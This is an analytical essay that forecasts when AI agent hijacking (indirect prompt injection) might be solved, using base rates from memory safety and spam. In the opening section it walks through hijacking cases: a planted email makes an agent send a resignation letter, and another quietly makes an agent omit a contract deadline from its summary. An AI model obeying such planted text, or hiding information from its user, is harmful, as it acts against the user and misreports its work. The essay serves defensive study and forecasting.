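# Forecasting progress on long-stalled AI security problems using base rates from computing

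## Agent hijacking and what would count as solving it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent works out the steps, reads what it needs and carries out the task. In agent hijacking, an attacker writes instructions into material that the agent will probably read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack is also called indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker never prompts the model directly.

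Researchers have known of agent hijacking since 2022, and at the end of 2026 it is still an open problem. A company deciding how much of its email an agent can access would like to know whether the weakness will fade with better training, whether agents need a different design first, or whether the weakness is permanent. Older security problems offer some help because forecasters can count their dates and outcomes. These problems include memory errors in software, spam, phishing, leaks through the physical behaviour of hardware, and doctored images that fool image-recognition systems. The counts are useful only if "solved" means the same thing in every case, but the meaning usually varies.

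### One hijacking, step by step

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a short example, which the company found by training a model to search for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser.

The attacker sends the user an email with instructions for the agent to write to the user's chief executive and resign on the user's behalf. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent opens the attacker's email while going through the inbox. The model's input now contains both the user's request and the text of the email. The agent never drafts the reply. Instead, the model produces a tool call (a structured command that the surrounding software executes) to send a resignation letter. The letter goes out because the agent is working in the user's own account.

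The attacker needed no password and no bug in the browser. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), separates the user task (here, the reply) from the injection task (here, the resignation). It counts an agent as hijacked if the agent completes the injection task, so planted text alone is not enough. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, since an agent can read a planted instruction and carry on with its work.

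A user would notice a resignation letter sent by a hijacked agent, but other hijackings can go undetected. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scenario, built for a public attack competition. A user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and a planted message makes the agent mark a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to complain, which complicates later attempts to count incidents.

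### Why the model follows planted text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Before each step, the agent's software joins the developer's rules, the user's request, the earlier steps and the latest tool output into one sequence. Trusted and untrusted text then pass through the same layers of the network, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* points out that no hard boundary separates them.

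Security engineers often compare agent hijacking to SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use a database. A careless website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into a string of code, so a visitor who types a fragment of code can change the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against assuming that this fix carries over to language models. He argues that a database can enforce a real difference between instructions and data, while inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

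Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the user, which from a tool and which is the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give some tags more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined what these tags do inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a token. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. It rated the model's reasoning passages as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and the figure was still 85% after the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, so the style of the passages outweighed their tags. Across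 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) complicate this in *Readable Before Actionable*. A classifier could still read the role of a passage after they changed its content and format, so the model does seem to keep some internal record of the source. Getting that record to govern behaviour was harder. Internal edits that strongly changed the choice of tool in short controlled tests were less dependable in longer runs, and edits that worked for one channel transferred poorly to another. The two papers disagree about how well a model registers where text came from, but neither finds anything that forces the model to act on that information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters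 and role labels as good engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

### In what sense the problem has stalled

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of a model following instructions inside a text it was supposed to translate. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) observed that programmers were building prompts by joining strings, the same practice that leads to SQL injection. He hoped for a similar fix, with separate parameters for instructions and data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separate parameters looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement on the current architecture of language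 models.

In those early cases, the hostile text came in through the prompt itself. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could hijack Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. The paper reported that effective mitigations were lacking.

Since then, developers have trained models to resist most known attacks, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports sharp differences between models in how often attacks succeed. The outcome of adaptive attacks, which are developed or adjusted against a particular defence, has hardly changed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero reported attack success rates in weaker tests or in static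 tests, which replay a fixed set of known attacks. Entrants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran broke all 13 models.

News reports from 2026 are similar. In June, Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, quoted Ariel Fogel calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of generative AI architecture. In July, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken agents within ten days through what she described as one shared flaw. So "stalled" is meant fairly narrowly here, since four years of work have made attacks harder but have not removed the condition they depend on.

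### Three outcomes, and where an estimate starts

Incremental work within the existing design, through better training, filters, detection and patching, may eventually bring hijacking under control. Alternatively, it may take an architectural change that removes the condition the attack depends on, which is that untrusted text can direct what the agent does.

David C cites an architectural rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email then could not send mail from the user's account, so it would hardly matter whether the agent tried to follow the email's instructions. This is close to what the *Lifecycle* survey describes as a mature solution, in which a model can read untrusted content for information but the content cannot change the model's goals,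 permissions or tool policies.

These two outcomes can be hard to tell apart. A program that inspects each action and blocks the suspicious ones resembles a structural barrier, but it relies on fallible predictions, so an attacker can look for harmful actions that it fails to block. A fair test is to suppose that an attacker has found wording that today's model would obey every time. The change is architectural if the harm still cannot happen because of how the model or the system around it works, and incremental if safety depends on such wording being hard to find.

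The remaining outcome is that nobody ever solves hijacking. OpenAI leans this way, comparing hijacking to scams, and David C thinks there is a good chance of it. Agents might still be usable through containment, which means keeping harm low enough for normal use while attacks continue and sometimes succeed. People already use plenty of technologies on those terms. No date can confirm "never", so forecasters have to predict whether hijacking will still be unsolved in a particular year, such as 2035, and handle the time after that separately.

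One sensible way to start estimating the probabilities of these outcomes is to look at what happened to similar problems. The reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to learn from, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred in it. Suppose engineers had closed four out of ten comparable problems within ten years of discovery. The starting estimate that they would close an eleventh in the same time would be 40%, to be adjusted up or down based on the details of that problem.

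Calculating the base rate is easy, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which cases to include and what to count as a solution. Including SQL injection, which looks like the closest relative of hijacking, gives a more optimistic rate. But if David C is right, the comparison is misleading, because fixing SQL injection required a boundary that language models lack.

### Four levels of "solved"

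People use the word for at least four different states of affairs:

1. A defence withstands adaptive attack at acceptable cost, counting lost usefulness and delay as well as money.
2. That defence is the default in new products, so a developer who takes no special care still gets it.
3. The installed base has it too, including old systems that nobody is eager to update.
4. Losses are too small to change behaviour. People use the technology much as they would if the attack did not exist.

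SQL injection passed through these stages at very different times. David C says researchers first described it in the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010. Parameterised queries were available well before the peak, but few of the websites that depended on databases had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and he now considers the flaw rare in websites. In 2010, a researcher could fairly have called SQL injection solved, while someone responsible for a large company's websites could fairly have called it one of their worst problems. One forecaster might record this as a problem solved within several years and another as one solved after two decades or more, so their base rates would differ.

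| Level | SQL injection, about 2010 | SQL injection, mid-2020s | Agent hijacking, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defence withstands adaptive attack at acceptable cost | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Default in new products | Seldom | Largely | No |
| 3. Installed base covered | No | Largely | No |
| 4. Losses too small to change behaviour | No | Largely | Few recorded incidents, but people hold back |

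The last cell needs explaining. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the main risks in applications that use language models. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP thinks the count understates the risk because security teams fight these attacks hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. Attacks that hide themselves from the user also lower the count. The low count therefore may not mean that level 4 has arrived before level 1.

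Another, seemingly stronger reason to doubt that level 4 has arrived is that people already behave differently because of hijacking. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where they can, and to avoid giving it broad instructions. David C tells organisations that a language model may be the wrong tool if their security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. If losses are low because people restrict or avoid these tools, that is weak evidence of a solution, and losses could rise as soon as people relax.

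The gap between a defence existing and being used everywhere also came up in *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (2025), an informal survey of 22 researchers after a machine-learning conference. It asked them for the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. According to the write-up, one well-defended system would not change the answer, because the worst outcome would happen on a different system.

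### From a vague question to two that can be settled

The forecasting site Metaculus asks its question writers to apply a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend splitting a question that fails into several specific, testable ones. "Will hijacking be solved?" fails because it doesn't specify a level, a type of attacker or a deadline.

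Vagueness of this kind is comfortable because nobody can prove the forecaster wrong. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people will announce that AI can never reason but avoid any claim that a result could refute. Trying to be precise doesn't fully remove the vagueness either. The play-money market *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* defines "reliably withstand" by three criteria: no research paper shows how to break the model, people generally agree that breaking it is hard, and it "has been out for a while". It also sets a reasonable standard, the robustness of ordinary software such as Linux or Chrome. But two traders could agree on every fact about a model and still dispute whether people "generally agree" or whether the model has been out long enough.

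Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes one such dispute, over a 2016 bet on cultured meat. The bet went to an arbiter because the parties had not defined "restaurant" or "regularly sell". Precise criteria can also cause problems. The same piece describes a question on a North Korean missile launch that required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The launch took place, but the Department never confirmed it, so the question resolved as "no".

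The attacker's budget is the item most often missing from a security question. CAISI saw average success across five injection tasks rise from 57% to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times instead of once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. To reduce that chance to one in 40, p would have to drop to roughly 0.005%, a hundredfold improvement. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn as they go and some scenarios are much easier than others, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

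With that in mind, here are two questions that a clairvoyant could answer. The first, the laboratory question, concerns level 1:

> By 31 December 2030, will Gray Swan, CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute publish a test that at least one publicly available agent passes? The test must have at least 40 scenarios, and adaptive attackers must make at least 500 attempts on each. An agent passes if the attackers break no more than one scenario in 40 and it completes at least 80% of the user tasks when no attack is present.

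The second, the product question, concerns level 2:

> By 31 December 2035, will one of the same three bodies publish a test in which at least five agent products from five different developers, each on the settings a new customer gets, meet that standard against the same number of attempts?

Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition with sponsors including the British institute, intends to publish quarterly updates. A test of this size is realistic, since the competition's 271,588 attempts averaged about 510 for each pairing of its 13 models and 41 scenarios. The 80% floor is a judgement, meant to stop an agent from passing by refusing to do anything. The attacker's budget is the same in both questions, so a gap between the answers reflects how far a defence has spread rather than a change in the difficulty of the test.

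Some further conditions apply to both. As in the competition, the attackers may see the conversation so far and the exact action they must trigger. Most real attackers would know less, so a pass is strong evidence that a defence works, but a fail is little guide to real-world losses. The developers must not have seen the scenarios beforehand. If all three bodies stop publishing, a test by another group independent of the developers can resolve the question on the same terms. If nobody runs a large enough test, the question is void, so that a cut in research funding isn't counted as a failed defence.

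A "yes" to the laboratory question does not establish which of the outcomes has occurred. The developer's published description of the passing agent is the evidence for that. If it describes only training, filters, detection and patching, incremental work sufficed. If it describes a mechanism that bars untrusted text from authorising actions, the change was architectural. A "no" in 2030 makes "never" somewhat more likely but does not establish what the answer will be in 2040.

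Level 4 is hard to treat this way. One participant in the conference poll guessed that damage would be less than $10 million by the end of 2025, and another predicted that no hijacking in the wild would be reported in two major newspapers. Both are far easier to check than "worst outcome". But real attackers choose their own budgets, so the question cannot specify a budget, and any source that might settle it would draw on public incident reports, which OWASP considers an undercount.

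## Memory safety: a known remedy that took decades to spread

Memory errors have the longest record of the older problems, and the remedy is almost as old as the problem. This makes them a good case for measuring how long a working defence takes to reach new products and then old ones.

### Two kinds of memory error

Suppose a program in C, the language most operating systems are written in, reserves eight bytes for a visitor's name. The next byte records whether the visitor is an administrator, with 0 for no and anything else for yes. If a visitor types nine characters, the program copies all nine, because C does not check lengths. The ninth replaces the 0, which makes the visitor an administrator. This error is called a buffer overflow. More serious attacks overwrite an address that determines which code runs next, and can thereby take over the whole program.

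A use-after-free bug occurs when a program uses memory it has already released. For example, a program stores a message in a block of memory and keeps a pointer, which records the block's address. Later it deletes the message and releases the block but keeps the pointer. The system then reuses the block for something else, perhaps a file from an attacker. When the program next follows the old pointer, it treats the attacker's data as the message.

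Bounds checking prevents the overflow by comparing each position with the size of the array before writing, so the ninth character causes an error and the flag stays at 0. Preventing a use-after-free requires control over when memory is released. Java and C# have a garbage collector, which frees a block only when no pointer leads to it. The compiler for Rust, a newer language meant for operating systems and browsers, rejects code in which a pointer could outlive its data.

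A memory-safe language prevents both errors. Programmers still make the same mistakes, but the program either fails to compile or crashes, no matter how clever the attacker is. Switching to such a language is therefore an architectural change.

### Known since the 1960s

In the early 1960s Tony Hoare's team at Elliott Brothers, a British computer maker, wrote a compiler for the language Algol 60 that checked every array access as the program ran. Years later, Hoare asked customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off for speed. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often array-access errors occurred. Hoare told this story in *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, his Turing Award lecture of October 1980, and noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users had still not learned the lesson.

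The security risk was also documented by then. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a routine that did not check addresses, which let a user overwrite part of the operating system and take control of the machine. In November 1988 the Morris worm spread across the early internet, partly by overflowing a buffer in a common network service, and crippled thousands of computers.

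Even so, most of the defences now in use came after 1996, when a writer called Aleph One published a detailed explanation of the technique. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) credits that open discussion with getting defences built into compilers, and blames secrecy for the earlier delay.

### Four defences and the ways around them

The new defences made memory errors in C programs harder to exploit without replacing C. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) reviewed about 30 years of this work.

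A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler puts between a buffer and the return address, where the program goes when a function ends. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, and the program stops. Attackers got past the canary with bugs that let them write directly to a chosen address, leaving the canary intact.

Non-executable memory stops the processor from running anything stored in an area meant for data, so attackers can't run code they inject there. Attackers responded by chaining together fragments of the program's own code. Address randomisation then moved code and data to unpredictable places, but attackers used a memory error to read one address from the running program and worked out the others from it. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that beat both defences together.

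Control-flow integrity checks the program's jumps against a set of permitted destinations. The set is approximate, so some wrong jumps pass. An attacker who changes only data, such as the administrator flag above, may not need a wrong jump at all.

Szekeres and colleagues write that from time to time "pundits have proclaimed that the problem had finally been solved", but later attacks proved them wrong. The hijacking defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had a similar history over a much shorter time.

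Researchers could also make C completely memory-safe with two tools, SoftBound and CETS, which together track the bounds and validity of every pointer. But programs protected this way took more than twice as long to run.

| Defence | Published | Average slowdown | In wide use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 1998 | Under 1% | Yes |
| Non-executable memory | By 2001 | About 0 | Yes |
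| Address randomisation | 2001 | About 0, or 10% for full coverage on 32-bit machines | Yes, often with partial coverage |
| Control-flow integrity | 2005 | About 15% | No |
| Complete memory safety for C | 2010 | 116% | No |

According to Szekeres and colleagues, defences that slowed programs by more than roughly 10% tended not to spread. Compatibility also mattered. One fairly strong defence with an average slowdown of about 10% went unused, which they attribute to its problems with unmodified libraries and with programs built from separate modules.

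### A flat share, and then a fall

In 2019, about 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed and entered in the public catalogue were memory-safety flaws. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) adds that this share had barely changed in over a decade, despite code review, training and automated analysis. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that around 70% of 912 serious bugs in Google's browser since 2015 were memory-safety flaws, and that half of those flaws were use-after-free bugs.

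The constant share suggests that two companies with plenty of money and skill could not eliminate this type of flaw by training programmers and testing code. Their incremental work may still have helped, since every type of flaw might have become rarer or harder to exploit at the same rate.

Android is the main exception. Around 2019 its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code and mostly left old code alone except to fix bugs. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the 2025 share below 20%, counting both Google's code and third-party open-source code.

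Memory safety's share of flaws can fall simply because other flaws multiply, so the absolute numbers matter too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019. Google extrapolated a 2024 total of 36 from the 27 counted by September. The decline is real, although Google's parallel work on hardening its older code may explain some of it.

### Why the old code can stay

The drop was large even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google attributes this to vulnerabilities having a half-life. People keep finding and fixing flaws in existing code, so fewer remain each year if little new code is added. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

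At a hypothetical company, programmers have long added 100 memory flaws a year, and people find and fix 100 a year. The average flaw survives for 2.5 years, the lifetime Google used in its simulation. The company then moves 80% of new development to a memory-safe language, so it adds 20 flaws a year. After t years, people find 20 + 80 × e^(−t/2.5) flaws a year.

| Years after the switch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
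|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flaws found that year | 100 | 74 | 56 | 31 | 21 |

The company has rewritten nothing, and its stock of unsafe code is still growing. The yearly count of flaws still falls by more than two thirds in five years, because most flaws were in recent code and there is now much less recent unsafe code. In practice, no company switches overnight. Google's simulation spreads the transition over ten years, in a codebase that doubles every six years, and the decline starts more slowly.

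The arithmetic depends on somebody fixing the old flaws. A router that never receives updates keeps every one it shipped with.

It also depends on the safe language being as safe as claimed. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's Rust, against about 1,000 for its C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in roughly five million lines. One flaw is weak evidence for a rate, and people have had less time to find flaws in newer code. But even with ten times as many flaws, the Rust code would have about one five-hundredth as many per line as the C and C++.

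The single flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers may bypass some of the compiler's checks. The standard library, which nearly all Rust programs build on, also contains unsafe code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes flaws that a Microsoft team found in the library, some of which could cause memory errors even in programs written entirely in safe Rust. Real Rust software can therefore still contain a few memory errors, even though the language's rules exclude the whole class.

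### Moving the check into hardware

Writing new code in a memory-safe language does not fix the billions of lines of C and C++ already running. Hardware could protect some of that code without a rewrite.

With memory tagging, which Arm specified in 2019, the chip attaches a small secret tag to each block of memory and to the pointers allowed to use it. If the tags differ, the chip blocks the access. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow into the next block fails. The system changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so an old pointer fails too.

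Apple found the original design too weak for use against live attackers, partly because it left some memory unchecked, and worked with Arm to improve it. After five years of work, Apple launched the resulting system with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the system takes up chip area, processor speed and memory for the tags. Apple's own attackers tried and failed to rebuild earlier real-world exploits against it.

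In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced a new exploit that took full control of a Mac with memory tagging switched on. Its researchers had developed it in about a week with help from an AI model. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, so the exploit is much less powerful than a remote takeover of an iPhone. Apple had never claimed that the protection was perfect. For example, memory tagging can't detect an overflow that stays inside one block of memory, because the whole block has the same tag. Memory tagging is therefore somewhere between an incremental defence and an architectural one, since it blocks many errors outright but an attacker with the right flaw can still get through.

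CHERI, a project that the University of Cambridge and SRI International began in 2010, goes further by replacing ordinary pointers with "capabilities", which carry their own bounds and permissions. The processor enforces these on every access, and the protection doesn't rely on a secret that an attacker could guess or leak. Arm produced a prototype board, Morello, in 2022. Developers have to recompile their software and sometimes adapt it, and CHERI has yet to reach mainstream phones or PCs.

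### Adoption in 2026

Even an effective hardware defence spreads only as fast as people buy new devices. Apple's full Memory Integrity Enforcement requires an A19, M5 or later chip, so older iPhones and Macs will never have it.

The technology blog Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) separates projects that have replaced working code with Rust from those that are adding Rust around it. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, now has Rust versions of basic commands such as the one for copying files. GitHub and Cloudflare have also replaced components. The Linux kernel, Windows, Android and Git are keeping their C and adding Rust around it. The Ubuntu tools had drawn 44 security advisories, none of them for memory errors, which suggests that a memory-safe language prevents those errors but not other security flaws.

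No figure newer than 2025 is available for Android's memory-safety share, and the 2025 figure may be out of date. Google's numbers imply about 150 Android vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2024. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports more than that in a single month. The two counts may not cover the same components, but a jump of this size could easily change that share.

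### Was the delay technical or economic?

The remedy was technically hard to apply to some software. Microsoft points out that most programming languages in use are already memory-safe, usually because they have a garbage collector, but operating systems and network software often need more speed than a garbage collector allows. Rust offered memory safety without one, at speeds comparable to C++, but its first stable version appeared only in 2015. Engineers couldn't simply add Rust's rules to C++ either. Google (2021) looked into this for Chrome and concluded that "the language just isn't designed that way". Engineers could then either make C++ safer but slower or switch languages.

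This gap explains less of the delay than it seems to. Hoare's customers accepted run-time checks on machines thousands of times slower than a 1990s PC. Multics, an operating system from the 1960s, largely avoided buffer overflows because its main language tracked string lengths. Bounds checks alone would have stopped the overflow that the Morris worm used, although they don't stop use-after-free bugs.

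A more likely explanation is the difference in who is harmed by errors. Hoare's customers ran their own programs, so an undetected error meant a wrong answer for them. A company selling a browser loses customers if the browser is slow, while most of the harm from a memory error falls on users, later, and often without their knowing the cause. The company can therefore tolerate memory errors causing 70% of vulnerabilities more easily than a 10% slowdown.

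Existing code also made memory safety harder to adopt. Szekeres and colleagues considered it unrealistic to rewrite it all, and most industry experts thought even annotating it by hand was impractical. Chrome's developers instead ran risky code in sandboxes, which are isolated processes with few privileges, but the Chromium project says this kept them only just ahead of attackers. Every sandbox uses memory, and by about 2020 the memory needed for new ones was already stopping developers from shipping some features, so fixing the errors at their source had become more practical.

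Android's experience supports the economic reading. Vander Stoep reports that Google's engineers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review. Google has an interest in the success of a strategy it chose, but the comparison uses changes of similar size from overlapping groups of engineers. If the comparison is right, the company that pays for the switch now also gets much of the benefit, which was seldom true of earlier defences.

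The delay looks mainly economic. Engineers had a remedy all along, but adopting it was expensive, and a technical gap made it much more expensive for systems software.

### Did the incremental defences work after all?

Canaries and randomisation were supposed to make flaws harder to use, so counting flaws may not show whether they worked. There is good evidence that flaws did become harder to use. *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) describes two decades in which attackers went from simple overflows to "complex-and-expensive chains of multiple exploits". Miller's figures from Microsoft, reported in PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, show that the number of flaws attackers exploited had fallen steadily since 2010, even as the number Microsoft fixed each year grew. Internet-wide worms had become rare. Apple says the only system-level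 attacks it sees on iPhones come from spyware that costs millions of dollars and targets very few people.

But some of the harm probably shifted to other kinds of attack. Miller found criminals relying more on phishing and other tricks that need no memory error. Investigators are also most likely to miss the targeted attacks that remain, so the fall in exploited flaws may be somewhat overstated.

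Well-funded attackers still favour memory errors as a way in. ITPro's *Inside Google's "promising and pragmatic" approach to fixing software development's memory safety problem* cites Google's estimate that 75% of the flaws used in zero-day exploits, which strike before a fix exists, are memory-safety flaws. The effort an attack takes can also fall again. For example, Calif spent a week on an attack against protections that Apple had spent five years developing, though the work required experts.

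The objection holds for ordinary users, because incremental work made memory errors a minor danger for most people well before safe languages reached systems software. That work did not protect journalists or dissidents as well against governments with large budgets.

### Dating the four levels

The dates below are for systems software, such as operating systems and browsers. Ordinary business applications got there much earlier, through languages like Java.

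| Level | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defence withstands adaptive attack at acceptable cost | About 2015 | First stable version of Rust |
| 2. Default in new products | About 2025 for Android; not reached across the industry | Android's net growth in Rust code slightly exceeded that in C++ |
| 3. Installed base covered | Not reached by December 2026 | Linux, Windows, Android and Git keep large amounts of C or C++ |
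| 4. Losses too small to change behaviour | By about 2019 for most users; not for spyware targets | Widespread attacks had become rare |

Level 4 came before levels 2 and 3, so the levels need not arrive in order. The starting point is also a matter of judgement. Counting from Anderson's 1972 report, level 1 took about 43 years. A forecaster who accepts Hoare's checks as the defence would say that level 1 was reached before 1972 and that the whole delay was in adoption.

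The ten years Android took to get from level 1 to level 2 are easier to apply to agents. The two questions about hijacking have deadlines five years apart, in 2030 and 2035. Android took twice as long, even with one company in charge of the platform. But developers replace AI models far more often than anyone replaces an operating system, so a defence that worked inside the model could spread much faster. A defence that required every email service and website to change would not have this advantage.

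## Spam: a problem contained by filtering but not ended

Engineers had a remedy for memory errors but took decades to apply it. Nobody has found a comparable remedy for spam, yet most email users now rarely think about the problem.

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker DEC, sent an advertisement to about 400 people on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Commercial spam took off after April 1994, when two American lawyers advertised their immigration services across thousands of online discussion groups. Email suited spammers even better, because it cost almost nothing to send and the mail protocol let senders claim to be anyone. By January 2004, according to Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, spam made up about 60% of email, up from 58% a month earlier. The figures came from Brightmail, a company that filtered mail for large internet providers.

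### A forecast with a deadline

That month Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News reported three remedies in *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*. The sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could solve, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that was easy for one message but impractical for millions. Gates's favourite was the third, a payment system in which recipients would set a price for mail from strangers and waive it if the message was welcome. According to the Irish Examiner's *Gates vows to have spam swallowed in two years*, he did not consider filters a "magic solution" because spammers used random words to get past them.

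By January 2006 the forecast had failed at all four levels, though not equally badly:

- **Level 1, a defence that withstands adaptive attack:** No. None of the three remedies was in general use, and spammers were still rewording their way past filters.
- **Level 2, default in new products:** Partly. Microsoft and others supplied filters as standard, and Gates had cited early reports of one blocking up to 95% of spam, but these were the filters that spammers were evading.
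- **Level 3, the installed base:** No. Many mail servers had little protection.
- **Level 4, losses too small to change behaviour:** No. In CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, Scott Chasin of the email security firm MX Logic said that any internet user could see the failure by opening an inbox.

A Microsoft spokesman had given Datamation a weaker prediction, that spam would be "down to a very manageable level". That came true some years late, mostly through the filters Gates had played down. Gates's deadline was also slipping. Virus Bulletin's *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004) noted that in November 2004, ten months after Davos, he was again hoping to have spam under control within two years.

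### How a filter scores a message

The programmer Paul Graham popularised Bayesian filtering in 2002. The filter counts how often each word appears in known spam and in legitimate mail. For a new message, it starts with the odds that any message is spam. For each word in the message, it then multiplies those odds by the share of spam containing the word divided by the share of legitimate mail containing it.

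Here is an example with invented word counts.

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |
| free | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Tuesday | 2% | 10% | 0.2 |

If 60% of mail is spam, the starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A message with all three words has odds of 1.5 × 40 × 3 × 0.2 = 36 to 1, which is a probability of 36/37, or 97%. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent. They aren't, but the method works well enough.

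The right threshold for blocking a message depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a real message is 19 times as bad as seeing a piece of spam, the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is spam is above 19/20, or 95%. This message, at 97%, is above that threshold and goes to the junk folder.

Suppose the spammer adds two more harmless words, each with a ratio of 0.2. The odds that the message is spam fall to 1.44 to 1, a probability of 59%, and it reaches the inbox. But once users report enough of these messages, the added words become common in spam too, so their ratios rise towards 1 and the probability rises back towards 97%.

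Spammers adapted to other defences as well. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how blacklists of known senders led them to use botnets, networks of hijacked computers with no record of spamming. In response to content filters, they used software to make every message different and sent more messages. By 2008, they were sending over 120 billion messages a day, by one estimate. Even so, the researchers set up test accounts with the popular webmail services and found that the services' filters worked very well against the campaigns in the study.

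### What a sale cost the spammer

The same researchers wanted to know how often spam leads to a purchase. They infiltrated a botnet called Storm and changed the links in some of its messages to point to a harmless copy of the spammers' pharmacy site. Over 26 days the botnet addressed almost 350 million of these messages. About 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, which is about one attempted purchase for every 12 million messages.

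The average order was just under $100. At a 50% commission, the top of the usual range, a million messages earned the spammer about $4. Hiring someone else to send them cost up to $80, so the researchers suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves. Twenty-eight sales from one campaign is a small sample, but the $4 estimate could be several times too low and still be far below $80.

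Suppose the owners spent $3 to send a million messages and earned $4, leaving a profit of $1. If filters then stopped half the messages that used to get through, income would drop to $2 and the owners would lose $1 per million, even though the other half still reached inboxes. Sending more would only increase the loss. In general, an attack is profitable only while the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. The argument is much weaker if attempts are almost free. If sending a million messages cost 10 cents, filters would have to stop over 97% of the messages that used to get through to make spam unprofitable.

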